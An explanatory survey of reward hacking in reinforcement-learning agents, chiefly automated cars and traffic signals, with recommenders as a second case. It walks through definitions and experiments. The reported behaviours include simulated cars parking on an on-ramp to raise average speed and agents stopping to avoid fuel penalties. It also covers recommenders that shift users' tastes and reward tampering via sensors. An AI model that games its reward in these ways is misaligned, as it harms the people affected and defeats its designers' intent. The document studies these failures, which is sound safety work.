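# Reward hacking in traffic-control and recommendation agents: how locally optimised objectives degrade system-wide outcomes

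## Proxy rewards, reward hacking and costs to others

Reward hacking occurs when a computer system that learns by trial and error raises its score while the outcome its designers wanted gets worse. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions a boat-racing game program that spun in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the track. More generally, optimising a measure tends to make it less reliable as a measure. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after a 1975 paper by Charles Goodhart on British monetary policy.

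A boat going round in circles harms nobody, but researchers and companies apply the same kind of learning to automated cars, traffic signals, route choice and the recommenders that pick videos and posts. In these systems the score usually measures something local, such as one junction's throughput or one user's clicks, and raising it can harm people elsewhere on the road network or the same users some months later. Writers disagree about whether all such harms count as reward hacking, and their disagreement is hard to follow without a little mathematics.

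### Learning from rewards

Reinforcement learning is a class of methods for training a program, called an agent, to make a sequence of decisions. An agent controlling a traffic signal, for example, observes a state at each step, such as the length of the queue on each approach and the current light. It then takes an action, either keeping the current green or switching. Cars move, new ones arrive, and the agent receives a reward, which is a number, perhaps minus one for every car still waiting. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions. In current systems it is usually a neural network, and it may be random, for instance giving a 70 per cent chance of switching in a certain state. Training runs the policy many times, mostly in a simulator, and adjusts it towards the actions that brought more reward.

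Training on the next reward alone would make a poor signal, since switching a light costs a few seconds before it helps anyone. The quantity to maximise is therefore the return, a sum of all future rewards in which later ones count for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, determines how far ahead a consequence can be and still affect training. *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that when γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts. When γ is 0.99 and each step lasts one second, a car waiting five minutes from now counts about a twentieth as much as a car waiting now.

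Because traffic is partly random, a policy π is trained to increase its expected return, J(π). The policy's occupancy measure records how often it visits each combination of state and action, with later visits discounted. J(π) is also the sum of these discounted counts, each weighted by the reward for its combination. The theory of reward hacking relies mainly on this fact.

### The proxy and the true reward

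No step in this procedure checks that the reward is what anybody wants. The true reward is the outcome the designers want, and the proxy reward is the measurable quantity they train the agent on.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a simulated highway on which a few automated cars drive among many human-driven ones. The true reward is the negative of the total commute time of all vehicles, and the proxy is average speed. This proxy is sensible because, when people drive normally, they get home sooner in faster traffic. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) gives the example of a recommendation service that aims to improve its users' well-being. Well-being is difficult to measure, so engineers train on clicks or watch time.

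The two examples differ in how directly researchers can measure the true reward. In a traffic simulator, they can train an agent on speed and then measure the exact effect on the true reward, everyone's commute time. No simulator can measure well-being, so claims that a recommender has hacked its reward rest on surveys, field experiments or models of users, each of which is itself a proxy.

### Two definitions

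Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

The definition requires only that some change of policy raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward, whether or not training would ever make that change.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. If the robot either cleans a room or leaves it, rewarding only the attic and the bedroom is safe, because no change in which rooms it cleans can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. Rewarding only the attic is not safe. A robot that switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic raises its proxy reward from zero to one but lowers its true reward from two to one, so the proxy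 and true rewards are a hackable pair.

The safe proxy also fails if the robot can randomise. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time gets a proxy reward of 0.5 and a true reward of 1.5. If it instead ignores the kitchen and cleans the attic 60 per cent of the time, its proxy reward rises to 0.6 but its true reward falls to 0.6. When probabilities can vary smoothly, an agent can give up all of a good that the proxy omits for a small increase in a good that the proxy includes.

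The same thing happens in general because expected return is a weighted sum, so it changes at a constant rate as the occupancy measure shifts in any given direction. Unless the expected returns of the two rewards rise and fall together in every direction, some small shift raises one and lowers the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all randomised policies, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum does not avoid the problem, because that set still allows small shifts in every direction. If the set of policies is finite, some useful unhackable proxy exists for any true reward, but training that adjusts a neural network gradually does not choose from a short list of policies.

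Almost every proxy that anyone would use fails this test, including many harmless ones. Skalse and colleagues call the definition "arguably too strict". A proxy can fail because some elaborate behaviour would score badly on it and do great good, even if training is very unlikely to find that behaviour. In their example, an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change in the process. They also say that a hackable pair is far from a guarantee of hacking. The theorem is best read as a warning about unlimited optimisation, and it does not help a traffic engineer tell a dangerous proxy from a tolerable one.

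Laidlaw and colleagues take up the problem from there. They want a definition that excludes silly proxies: if somebody trains an agent on the exact negative of the true reward, the true reward will fall, but nobody would call that hacking, since the reward was never a reasonable stand-in. They also want a threshold, because a mediocre result is not necessarily a hacked one. They get both from a base policy, a known way of behaving that serves as the standard of comparison. A reward function qualifies as a proxy if it has a positive correlation with the true reward across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy:

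J_true(π) < J_true(π_base).

In the highway setting, the base policy is a standard model of human driving, under which speed and commute time are correlated. Automated cars trained on speed alone block an on-ramp, which leaves commuters worse off than ordinary driving would.

The correlation constrains the proxy only in states that the base policy visits. Elsewhere the two rewards may differ by any amount, and Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) note in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that an agent might exploit precisely these unvisited regions under intensive optimisation. Human drivers hardly ever stop for good on a ramp, so their driving provides no evidence about whether speed still reflects commute time when someone does. The correlation therefore depends on the driving policy as well as the two rewards. Pan and colleagues, who also replaced commute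 time with speed at a highway merge, found a negative correlation over runs of the policies they were training.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) observes that this definition is less strict than Skalse and colleagues'. It is also much closer to what people usually mean. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) object that the base policy is a free parameter. If the chosen base is excellent, an agent can fall short of it and still do good. They add that a single reference point gives no measure of severity, so a policy barely worse than the base and a ruinous one get the same classification. They object similarly to hackability, because knowing that a pair is hackable does not show whether the trained policy helps or harms. They would measure harm relative to the value obtained without deploying the agent,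 and judge its severity against a second, far worse reference point that is unrelated to human preferences.

The objection about the free parameter matters more for recommenders than for traffic. In traffic, ordinary human driving is a natural base, and falling below it means roughly that road users would have been better off with the agent switched off. Recommenders have no such obvious base. It could be a list of posts by date, last year's ranking, or no recommendations at all, and the same system might count as hacking against one of these and as an improvement against another. In both domains, the definition also lacks a scale for the size of the loss, so it covers both a policy that adds a second to the average commute and one that strands drivers indefinitely.

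### Wrong weights, wrong concept, wrong scope

Pan and colleagues sort faulty proxies into three kinds by what is wrong with them, and give an example of each from traffic.

A proxy has the wrong weights when it includes the right objectives but gives them the wrong relative importance. Suppose a city wants short commutes and also gentle acceleration, because hard acceleration burns more fuel. If the reward counts both but gives acceleration too little weight, an agent that optimises it will produce traffic that emits too much carbon.

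Ontological misspecification means that the proxy captures the same idea as the intended objective but through a different quantity. For example, a designer can measure congestion by average commute time or by average speed, but an agent may find a way to raise the average speed without shortening the average commute.

A proxy has the wrong scope when it measures the right thing over too small a domain. For example, a city might monitor speed only on highways because monitoring every road is too expensive, and an agent trained on those readings can push congestion onto local streets.

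Pan and colleagues built nine such proxies across four simulated tasks: traffic, pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and an Atari game. By their count, the true reward dropped under five of them. These were one of the four with wrong weights, three of the four with the wrong concept, and the only one with the wrong scope. Nine hand-built cases are too few to show that misjudged weights are the mildest fault, and the categories are not sharply separated. For example, they classify their pandemic proxy as having the wrong concept because it ignored the political cost of restrictions, but it could also be described as giving that cost a weight of zero.

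Many complaints about traffic and recommendation agents stem from the scope of the proxy, which Pan and colleagues note can be too narrow in space or time. The highway readings are an example of narrow spatial scope. In time, a signal agent scored over ten minutes is not penalised for building a queue that blocks the next junction after fifteen, and a recommender scored on clicks within one visit is not penalised when the user later abandons the service. A low discount factor has the same effect without an explicit cut-off, because it gives late consequences very little weight.

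A proxy can also leave people out. Average vehicle speed counts a bus with fifty passengers the same as a car with only a driver, and it excludes pedestrians at the crossing. Watch time measures only viewers, so it excludes the people a video is about. Measuring for longer or over more roads would not correct these problems.

### Costs to others

A negative externality is a harm that an agent's action does to others and that the agent's own reward does not count. The term comes from economics, where the standard example is a factory whose smoke dirties the neighbours' washing. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) brought the idea into the discussion of learning agents through its treatment of side effects. A robot rewarded for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its path, because the reward does not account for vases. The paper suggests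 that avoiding side effects is a proxy for avoiding negative externalities, since nobody needs to prevent a side effect that everybody likes.

The idea of an externality overlaps with that of a scope that leaves people out, but scope is a property of the reward function, while an externality is something that happens to a person. A person can suffer an externality whether the designer overlooked them or left them out on purpose.

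This makes it possible to separate three failures that discussions of these systems tend to run together.

A bad metric mismeasures the interests of the people it covers. For example, a viewer might watch each clip to the end because it promises a revelation that never comes, and then regret the evening. The system counts the watch time as a success, even though it did not benefit the viewer it was meant to serve.

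A score can be accurate and still leave out harm to other people. If a navigation app saves drivers four minutes by sending them down a residential street, its score correctly records the time saved but omits the harm to residents.

A recommender can raise its score by changing the people it measures, which is called user tampering. If it gradually shifts a user's tastes or opinions towards material that easily holds attention, the user will later click on that material with sincere enthusiasm. The score may be accurate both before and after the shift, even though the user has changed.

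Fixing one of these problems does not fix the others. A better measure of satisfaction helps the regretful viewer, and counting the residents' delay and noise helps the residents. For the user whose tastes changed, somebody first has to decide whether the earlier or the later tastes should count, because better measurement cannot settle that question.

Some writers would reserve the term reward hacking for cases where the metric is bad. Amodei and colleagues list side effects and reward hacking as separate problems. For them, hacking requires a clever, easy solution that satisfies the letter of the objective but perverts its spirit, such as a cleaning robot covering up a mess to avoid seeing it. The broken vase involves no such trick. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) makes the same distinction, between features that designers left out and loopholes that optimisation exploits. The distinction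 is useful because calling both hacking would shift blame from human decisions to software. If the operator of a junction wants only that junction to flow, an agent that achieves this has done its job, since the proxy and the true reward coincide, and the next district should complain to the operator.

Whether influencing users counts as reward hacking is less settled. Skalse and colleagues treat reward tampering as a special case of reward hacking, though they find the boundary between tampering and ordinary gaming imprecise. In reward tampering, an agent corrupts the process that generates its reward, for instance by interfering with a sensor. When the reward comes from clicks, users in effect serve as the sensor, so influencing them resembles tampering. The resemblance is limited, because a person's tastes can change, for example when they come to enjoy opera, without anything having been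 corrupted.

Under the formal definitions, what matters is whether the true reward went down, whether or not the agent used a trick. Optimising a reward that omits something important can lower the true reward just as optimising one with a loophole can. More recent usage is also loose. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking into flawed rewards and insufficiently constrained environments, and calls the boundary between them fuzzy.

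From here on, "reward hacking" has the wide sense of optimising a proxy until the true reward is worse than under an ordinary, unoptimised policy. The true reward is the outcome for the whole road network, or for everyone a service affects. A traffic signal that clears its own junction by jamming the next one is reward hacking if total delay ends up higher than under ordinary signal timing. If the signal moves some delay onto a side street but still lowers total delay, it is not reward hacking, though it still imposes an externality on people there.

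## Automated cars that block an on-ramp to raise average speed

The blocked on-ramp example comes from traffic experiments by Pan and colleagues, who tested whether reward hacking gets worse as agents become more capable. They trained many policies on the same flawed reward, mainly varying the size of the neural network, and then scored each policy on the true reward.

### The simulated roads

Pan and colleagues used Flow, a program for training agents in SUMO, a popular traffic simulator. Most of the simulated cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard approximation of human driving. At each moment a driver in this model accelerates at the rate

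dv/dt = a[1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²]

where v is the car's speed, v₀ is the speed the driver would like, s is the gap to the car in front and a is the driver's maximum acceleration. The gap the driver wants, s*, grows with speed and with how quickly the car is closing on the one ahead. On an empty road the last term is close to zero, so the car speeds up until it reaches v₀. In traffic, the last term makes it brake when the gap is too small.

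The formula also explains why merging slows a highway down. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) uses the same model, with settings that give a driver following at 20 metres per second a desired gap of about 27 metres. If a car from a ramp merges into the middle of that gap at the same speed, s*/s becomes 2 and the driver brakes hard, at about 4 metres per second squared. The driver behind then has to brake too, and the braking spreads back along the lane.

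In the automated cars, a learned policy replaces this formula. For each car it controls, the policy observes the position and speed of that car and of the cars directly ahead and behind, then sets the car's acceleration. It does not observe the rest of the road.

Pan and colleagues built two road networks. In the merge network, cars from an on-ramp join a straight highway. In the bottleneck network, one to four automated cars and 10 to 20 human-driven cars pass through a stretch that narrows from four lanes to two and then to one.

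Pan and colleagues trained the policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm in which an actor network chooses the accelerations and a critic network predicts the return from each situation. When an action turns out better than the critic predicted, PPO makes that action more likely, but it limits the size of each change so that a few lucky runs cannot change the policy drastically. The two networks were always the same size. Across all their tasks, they varied the number of parameters by a factor of between 100 and 10,000.

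### Four flawed rewards

The true reward in the traffic experiments is higher for short commutes and gentle acceleration. Pan and colleagues trained agents on four altered versions of it and recorded whether the true reward dropped, and whether it dropped abruptly as the networks grew.

| Change to the reward | Kind of fault | True reward dropped? | Abruptly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too small a penalty on acceleration | Wrong weights | No | No |
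| Too small a penalty on lane changes | Wrong weights | Yes | Yes |
| Average speed in place of commute time | Wrong concept | Yes | Yes |
| Speed measured only near the merge | Wrong scope | Yes | Yes |

The acceleration proxy was probably harmless because it still counted commute time in full, so a policy that drove a little too hard would still get people home. But the lane-change proxy also had the wrong weights and did lead to hacking, so a designer can't tell from wrong weights alone how much trouble to expect. The harm seems to depend on whether some available behaviour gains a lot on the proxy while doing much worse on the true objective. For instance, when the reward covers only the stretch near the merge, a queue further back doesn't lower the agent's reward.

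Pan and colleagues describe the resulting behaviour most fully for the merge network when policies are rewarded for average speed instead of commute time. Policies with small neural networks drive the automated cars up the ramp and merge, which slows the highway traffic slightly. Policies with larger ones keep the cars stopped on the ramp. Highway drivers then no longer have to brake for merging cars, and because they greatly outnumber the cars on the ramp, the average speed of all vehicles rises. But the passengers on the ramp are stuck, and average commute time rises sharply. Laidlaw and colleagues, who reproduced the behaviour, note that a stopped car also blocks the cars behind it.

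### Why a parked car raises the average

An invented example with round numbers shows how average speed can rise while average travel time gets worse. Nine cars on a highway and one on a ramp each have 1,200 metres to travel. If the ramp car merges, the highway cars average 24 metres per second and finish in 50 seconds, and the ramp car averages 20 and finishes in 60. If the ramp car stops and stays there, it never finishes, but the highway cars travel at 30 metres per second and finish in 40 seconds.

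| | Mean speed while the highway cars are moving | Mean trip time so far |
|---|---|---|
| Ramp car merges | 23.6 m/s | 51 s |
| Ramp car blocks, after 150 seconds | 27 m/s | 51 s |
| Ramp car blocks, after ten minutes | 27 m/s | 96 s |

With blocking, the mean trip time is (9 × 40 + w)/10 seconds, where w is how long the ramp car has been waiting. It passes 51 seconds once w exceeds 150, and it keeps rising for as long as the car is stuck. The mean speed does not reflect this growing delay, because a car lowers it as much as it can by stopping, and waiting another hour does not lower it further.

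Blocking raises the mean speed when there are at least four highway cars for each car on the ramp, because each highway car gains 6 metres per second and the ramp car loses 20. With only three, blocking lowers the mean speed, and an agent trained to maximise mean speed would do better to merge. A reward that is safe on a quiet road could therefore become hackable as traffic increases.

In this example, the proxy looks sound in normal traffic because it nearly matches the speed found by dividing 1,200 metres by the mean trip time. When the ramp car merges, the speed based on trip time is 23.5 metres per second and the ordinary average is 23.6, so a designer comparing the two would have no reason to prefer either. After ten minutes of blocking, the speed based on trip time is at most 12.5 metres per second, while the ordinary average is 27.

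A short test would also miss the problem. During the first 150 seconds, blocking improves both the mean speed and the mean trip time measured up to that point, so anyone who stopped the simulation at two minutes would conclude that the policy was better on both measures.

The reward covers everyone who is harmed here, since the average includes the parked car's speed of zero. The problem is a bad metric, and measuring more roads or more people would not fix it.

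### Network size and finer control

As the network grows, the cars switch abruptly from merging to parking. Pan and colleagues plotted both rewards against the number of parameters and found a threshold at which the proxy reward jumps and the true reward falls steeply. They call this a phase transition, borrowing the term from physics, and found one for every traffic proxy that led to hacking. They worry that these sudden shifts make monitoring difficult. An engineer extrapolating from smaller networks would expect the next size up to merge a little better, but its cars would block the ramp. If the engineer tracked only the proxy reward, the jump would look like a major improvement.

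It is unclear why network size matters so much for this behaviour, since even a very small network can represent a constant command to brake. More likely, larger networks make the search during training more effective, so PPO is better able to move away from policies that merge, but the experiments do not separate this effect from that of representational capacity. Pan and colleagues caution that larger models are not always more capable agents.

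For that reason they also varied the precision of control. They rounded each acceleration that the policy chose to the nearest multiple of a fixed step, and compared coarse and fine steps while keeping the network the same size. With finer steps, the proxy reward, which the agent was trained to raise, stayed roughly constant while the true reward fell. A chart of the proxy reward would therefore not have shown the loss.

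Greater capability is not always harmful. In their Atari game, Pan and colleagues rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and used the game score as the true reward. Larger networks flew better, passed more checkpoints and scored higher on both the proxy and true rewards. The acceleration proxy also did no damage at any network size they tried. More capable agents are dangerous when the reward can be exploited, and it is hard to know in advance which rewards can be.

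### Why two studies found opposite correlations

Pan and colleagues' negative correlation between speed and the true reward, and Laidlaw and colleagues' positive one, come from different samples of driving.

In Laidlaw and colleagues' sample, the automated cars imitate the Intelligent Driver Model, so speed varies mainly because traffic is lighter or heavier. If heavy traffic halves every speed in the example above, the mean speed falls from 23.6 metres per second in light traffic to 11.8, and the mean trip lengthens from 51 seconds to 102. Faster traffic goes with shorter trips, so the two rewards rise and fall together.

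Pan and colleagues instead took policies from their own training runs. For each network size, they chose one policy from the first 1 per cent of training and the later policy with the highest proxy reward, and ran each 30 times. The important difference among such runs may be whether the ramp cars move. A run with merging gives an average speed of 23.6 metres per second and trips of 51 seconds, while a run with ten minutes of blocking gives 27 metres per second and 96 seconds, so faster traffic goes with longer trips. A barely trained policy can produce the same pattern, since erratic acceleration will sometimes leave a car standing on the ramp.

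If a designer checks a proxy against recorded human driving, the proxy will look sound, because the recordings contain none of the behaviour that breaks it. Checking it on the policies in training would reveal the negative correlation between proxy and true reward here, but only if the designer can measure the true reward. Even a positive correlation in training doesn't rule out hacking. This was the only environment Pan and colleagues tested where the correlation was negative, and they saw hacking in others where it was strongly positive.

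### How much the simulations establish

Laidlaw and colleagues measured how much worse the blocked ramp is than ordinary driving, using a true reward that is negative because it penalises commute time. In thousands, the policy that imitates human driving scored −2.28. Policies trained on average speed scored a median of −57.4 over five training runs, about 25 times worse. Policies trained directly on the true reward scored −0.93, better than the imitation of human driving. The simulator and the algorithm could therefore produce good driving, so the fault lay in the average-speed reward. The factor of 25 depends partly on how long the simulation runs, because a parked car's commute time grows with every simulated second.

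The evidence is thinner for the lane-change proxy and the proxy that covers only the merge area. Pan and colleagues report that the true reward dropped as agents became more capable, but this compares learned policies with one another, so it doesn't show that the agents did worse than human drivers would have.

These experiments don't measure how often hacking would occur in practice. Pan and colleagues built their proxies to study misspecification. Laidlaw and colleagues needed hacked policies to test a remedy, so they adjusted their training settings to produce hacking. They also used a large network, with four layers of 512 units. By contrast, the trustworthy policy that Pan and colleagues chose for the same merge in their benchmark for detecting hacked policies had four hidden units in total.

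A traffic engineer could easily have chosen average speed as a proxy in good faith. *Flow* (2017), the paper that introduced the simulator, lists system-wide average speed and fuel consumption among the objectives that researchers can train controllers to optimise.

The simulated road is less realistic. It consists of two small road networks, and the simulated human drivers respond only to the car in front, so they never sound a horn, drive round the obstruction or call the police. If a real car parked on a ramp, someone would intervene within minutes, so this exact failure would probably be caught on the first test drive. Subtler versions, such as automated cars that wait a few seconds longer than a person would at a merge, could go unnoticed for much longer.

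### What a highway trial had to guard against

Learned controllers have driven cars on public highways, and their designers met several of the same problems. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) describes the largest test of automated cars for smoothing traffic, in which researchers ran learned controllers on 100 cars on the I-24 highway in Nashville in November 2022. CIRCLES, a consortium led by four American universities, organised the test. According to *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023), the consortium trained more than 150 drivers, and almost 300 roadside cameras covered the test stretch.

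Jang and colleagues wanted automated cars to reduce stop-and-go waves, in which one driver brakes slightly, the next brakes harder, and some way back the traffic stops for no visible reason. An automated car that leaves a larger gap can absorb the slowdown, which saves fuel for everyone behind. The true goal was the fuel economy of all the traffic, but a reward that arrives only once, at the end of a run, is hard to learn from, so they looked for a proxy they could compute at every moment. They published five successive versions and described what went wrong with each in simulation.

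The first version of the reward penalised the automated car for its own fuel use and for hard acceleration. The simulated cars crashed to avoid accumulating further penalties. They also opened very large gaps, which scored well under the model used to calculate fuel use. The second version added a constant bonus at each step, presumably to make staying on the road worthwhile, and a penalty for gaps that were too small or too large. The crashes continued, and most controllers made fuel economy worse. Some saved fuel for the automated car, but not for the traffic as a whole. The reward covered only the automated car, a more ordinary scope failure than the car that parked on the ramp.

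In the third version, the reward counted the fuel used by the automated car and the 24 human-driven cars behind it. The crashing and stopping ended, and fuel economy across the simulated traffic rose by 20 per cent. The wider reward probably caused much of the improvement, but Jang and colleagues also lengthened the training horizon and gave the policy a record of the leading car's past speeds, so the comparison does not isolate the reward's effect. The car still behaved poorly in one respect, keeping the largest gap the rules permitted. In the fourth version, a small penalty on gap size reduced the gaps to a reasonable length, and the gain in fuel economy reached 23 per cent.

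In the acceleration-based versions, fixed rules supplemented the reward. One forced the car to speed up if the gap grew beyond 120 metres or six seconds of travel, whichever was longer, and another made it brake if a collision was close. The reward penalised the policy whenever a rule took over, so that the policy would not come to rely on the rules. Jang and colleagues say that some limit on large gaps was needed to prevent "the degenerate energy-optimal solution: to simply come to a stop". A stationary car burns little fuel, so stopping would score well on energy use, just as blocking the on-ramp raised average speed by keeping cars off the highway.

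The fuel model could also mislead training. A realistic model of one vehicle has jumps where the gears change, and an optimiser can exploit these by varying the car's speed in ways that save fuel only in that vehicle. The team replaced it with a smoother model that averages over these jumps, making steady driving the most fuel-efficient. The smoother model is somewhat less accurate for any single car, but it makes the reward harder to exploit.

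Jang and colleagues found another failure only because they measured speed and throughput as well as fuel. The controller that did best in congestion also raised fuel economy in free-flowing traffic, from 36.9 to 49.2 miles per gallon in one simulated test, but it did so largely by slowing the traffic, and average speed fell by 28 per cent. Above 60 miles per hour, the deployed system therefore switched to another controller, which left free-flowing traffic at about its normal speed and saved essentially no fuel there. In a simulated stop-and-go wave with 4 per cent of cars automated, the combined system raised fuel economy from 37.9 to at least 46 miles per gallon, while average speed fell by about 2 per cent.

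The deployed controller also had less freedom than its predecessors. It could only adjust the speed setting of the car's cruise control and choose among three following distances, of roughly 1.2, 1.5 and 2 seconds. Jang and colleagues made this change to use nearly 100 cars instead of a few and to keep the manufacturer's safety features in control. Pan and colleagues' results on the precision of control suggest that the change may also have unintentionally left the policy less room to exploit its reward.

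These rewards still counted only some drivers. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which describes training a related I-24 controller, used a one-lane simulator and runs of 50 seconds, whereas blocking in the ramp example looks like an improvement for the first 150 seconds. Jang and colleagues added a lane-change model to test how their controllers coped with cars cutting in, but the fuel term in the reward covered only the automated car and the vehicles following it. It left out drivers in the next lane and those waiting to join from a ramp.

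## Traffic signals that optimise a single junction

A traffic signal affects more people than a single automated car because everyone who reaches the junction has to obey it. But researchers tend to score a signal agent only on the lanes leading to its own junction. In simulators, such agents often outperform the kind of signal control cities use now. They can also fill the next road with cars that cannot move on, or keep a few drivers at a red light for many minutes. How often these problems occur depends on the reward, the road layout and the amount of traffic.

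### How a signal agent works

A signal has a few phases, which are groups of green lights that do not conflict, such as those for both directions of the main road. Every few seconds the agent picks a phase, and if the phase changes, the lights first turn yellow.

*Reward Function Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (Koohy, Stein and colleagues, 2022) uses a typical design. The agent observes the current phase, the number of vehicles in each incoming lane, their speed, the queue length and how long the vehicles have waited. An emulated signal controller between the agent and the lights inserts the yellow phase and enforces a minimum green time, so even an agent with a badly chosen reward cannot break these safety rules.

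The training method is deep Q-learning. A neural network estimates Q(s, a), the return that the agent can expect if it picks phase a in state s and continues to choose well afterwards. After each step, training moves the estimate towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

This is the reward r that the agent just received, plus the discounted estimate for the best phase a′ in the new state s′. After training, the agent picks the phase with the highest estimate.

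The reward usually comes from one of three measurements. A queue-length reward is minus the number of vehicles standing at the junction. A waiting-time reward is minus the total time those vehicles have waited. A throughput reward is the number of vehicles crossing the junction in each step. Detectors or cameras at the junction can supply all three within seconds.

### Why travel time is rarely the reward

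Cities mostly want shorter travel times, but *DenseLight* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons why travel time is a poor reward for training a traffic signal. It is not known until the car has left the network, and by then the car has passed several other signals. If a car crosses six junctions in eight minutes and each signal makes a decision every five seconds, the signals make nearly 600 decisions during the trip, and the travel time does not show which of them were bad.

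Lin and colleagues' solution is to reward each agent for lost distance. At every moment, a car falls behind a car travelling at top speed by the difference between the two speeds. Over a trip that lasts T seconds and covers a distance d, the gap adds up to

v_max × T − d

where v_max is the top speed. For example, a car that could travel at 10 metres per second but needs 100 seconds for a 600-metre route loses 400 metres. If it needs only 80 seconds, it loses 200. Because the route is fixed, reducing the lost distance is the same as reducing the travel time, and each junction can measure its own part of the loss straight away.

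The equivalence holds only for the sum over all junctions. An agent scored only on its own junction can still improve its score by sending cars into a queue at the next junction, where their lost distance counts against a different agent.

In practice, rewarding lost distance, which matches travel time exactly, brought only a modest benefit over rewarding queue length. Lin and colleagues trained the same agent with different rewards on seven sets of traffic data from Jinan, Hangzhou and New York. Trips were at most 7 per cent longer with the queue-length reward than with the lost-distance reward. On the largest network, with 196 New York junctions, the average trip took 1,026 seconds with queue length and 963 with lost distance. It took 1,056 seconds when the agents were rewarded for travel time itself, measured junction by junction. That reward matched the goal exactly but carried less information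 about how congested each junction was.

A reward based on a version of pressure, the queue waiting to enter a road minus the queue already on it, failed badly on a network of 48 New York junctions. Trips averaged 1,557 seconds, compared with 162 when the reward was based on queue length and 1,070 when the lights ran on a fixed timetable. On all three Jinan data sets, the same pressure reward had come within a second of the queue-length reward or beaten it, so testing only in Jinan would not have revealed the problem.

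### Comparing rewards on the same roads

Koohy and colleagues compared eleven rewards in a simulation of part of Ingolstadt, Germany, with traffic calibrated to real demand and a separate agent at every junction. They ran each reward 20 times and compared the results with MOVA, a widely used British system that extends greens when traffic is heavy but does not learn. The table gives the average waiting time per vehicle, in seconds, for seven of the rewards.

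| Reward | Normal traffic | 50 per cent more traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting time, scaled by the longest wait | 29 | 174 |
| Total waiting time | 34 | 186 |
| Longest wait multiplied by queue length | 41 | 118 |
| Longest wait | 45 | 182 |
| Queue length | 67 | 320 |
| MOVA, for comparison | 163 | 220 |
| Pressure | 275 | 652 |
| Average speed | 1,282 | 1,380 |

MOVA can serve as the base policy here. In normal traffic, seven of the eleven rewards produced shorter waits than MOVA, often by a wide margin. In heavier traffic only four did, all of them based on how long vehicles had waited. The reward based on queue length produced less than half of MOVA's waiting time in normal traffic, but almost one and a half times as much in heavier traffic. A designer who tested it only in normal traffic would have missed this problem before installing the system.

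Average speed performed far worse than any other reward. At normal demand, vehicles waited for more than 21 minutes, about nine-tenths of their trip time. Yet Koohy and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which average speed worked best at an isolated junction. They suspect that the agents could not learn from it in a network because the upstream signal, whose policy keeps changing during training, largely determines how fast cars arrive.

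Another possible explanation is that the agents exploited their reward, perhaps by keeping one street moving and neglecting another, much as the automated cars did by parking on the ramp. Koohy and colleagues report how long vehicles waited but not the average speeds the agents achieved, so it is unclear whether the agents exploited the reward or learned nothing useful.

Schumacher, Adriano and Giese (2023), in *Challenges in Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning-based Traffic Signal Control*, made this distinction explicit. They aimed to reduce carbon dioxide emissions at one simulated junction. They checked whether each agent had learned its reward properly by comparing its score with the best that any agent achieved on that reward. They also checked whether higher scores went with lower emissions, because an agent can learn its reward well and still have learned the wrong thing.

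An agent trained directly on emissions, the true reward, improved a little at the start of training and then stopped improving. It ended with higher emissions than an agent trained on a proxy, average speed.

For the second test, they calculated the rank correlation between reward and emissions over training. This correlation ranges from −1 to 1 and should be strongly negative if reward is a good proxy for low emissions.

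| Reward | Correlation with emissions |
|---|---|
| Queue length and braking combined | −0.89 |
| Average speed | −0.83 |
| Queue length | −0.36 |
| Braking | +0.51 |

The braking reward penalises hard braking, which wastes fuel, but emissions rose as the agent's score rose. This may be because a car waiting at a long red light does not brake, but its engine keeps running. However, the best reward that Schumacher and colleagues found combined braking and queue length at equal weights. Combining queue length with average speed did not help, and the agent did well only if the queue's weight was close to zero. They admit that they cannot predict which combinations will work from how each measurement performs alone.

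### Drivers who never get a green

Koohy and colleagues argue that queue length performs poorly as a reward in heavy traffic because it neglects side streets. An agent judged only on queue length will nearly always favour the direction with the most traffic, so drivers on the cross street may wait a very long time, a problem traffic engineers call starvation. The researchers did not measure waits on side streets separately, but the arithmetic of the rewards supports their explanation.

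A queue-length reward deducts one point per step for every stopped car, so the penalty is 10 points whether one car waits ten steps or ten cars wait one step each. A reward based on total waiting time deducts each car's accumulated wait at every step, so the penalty for a car grows faster than the length of its wait. Under this reward, the penalty for the single car is 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 points, while the penalty for the ten cars together is still 10.

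Discounting widens the difference. With a discount factor of 0.99, a car that waits forever reduces a queue-length agent's return by 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100 points. If a green for the side street would immediately add more than 100 points in penalties from the main road, the agent gets a higher return by leaving that driver at the red light until more cars join the queue. Under the waiting-time reward, the same endless wait reduces the return by 10,000 points, so the driver gets a green much sooner.

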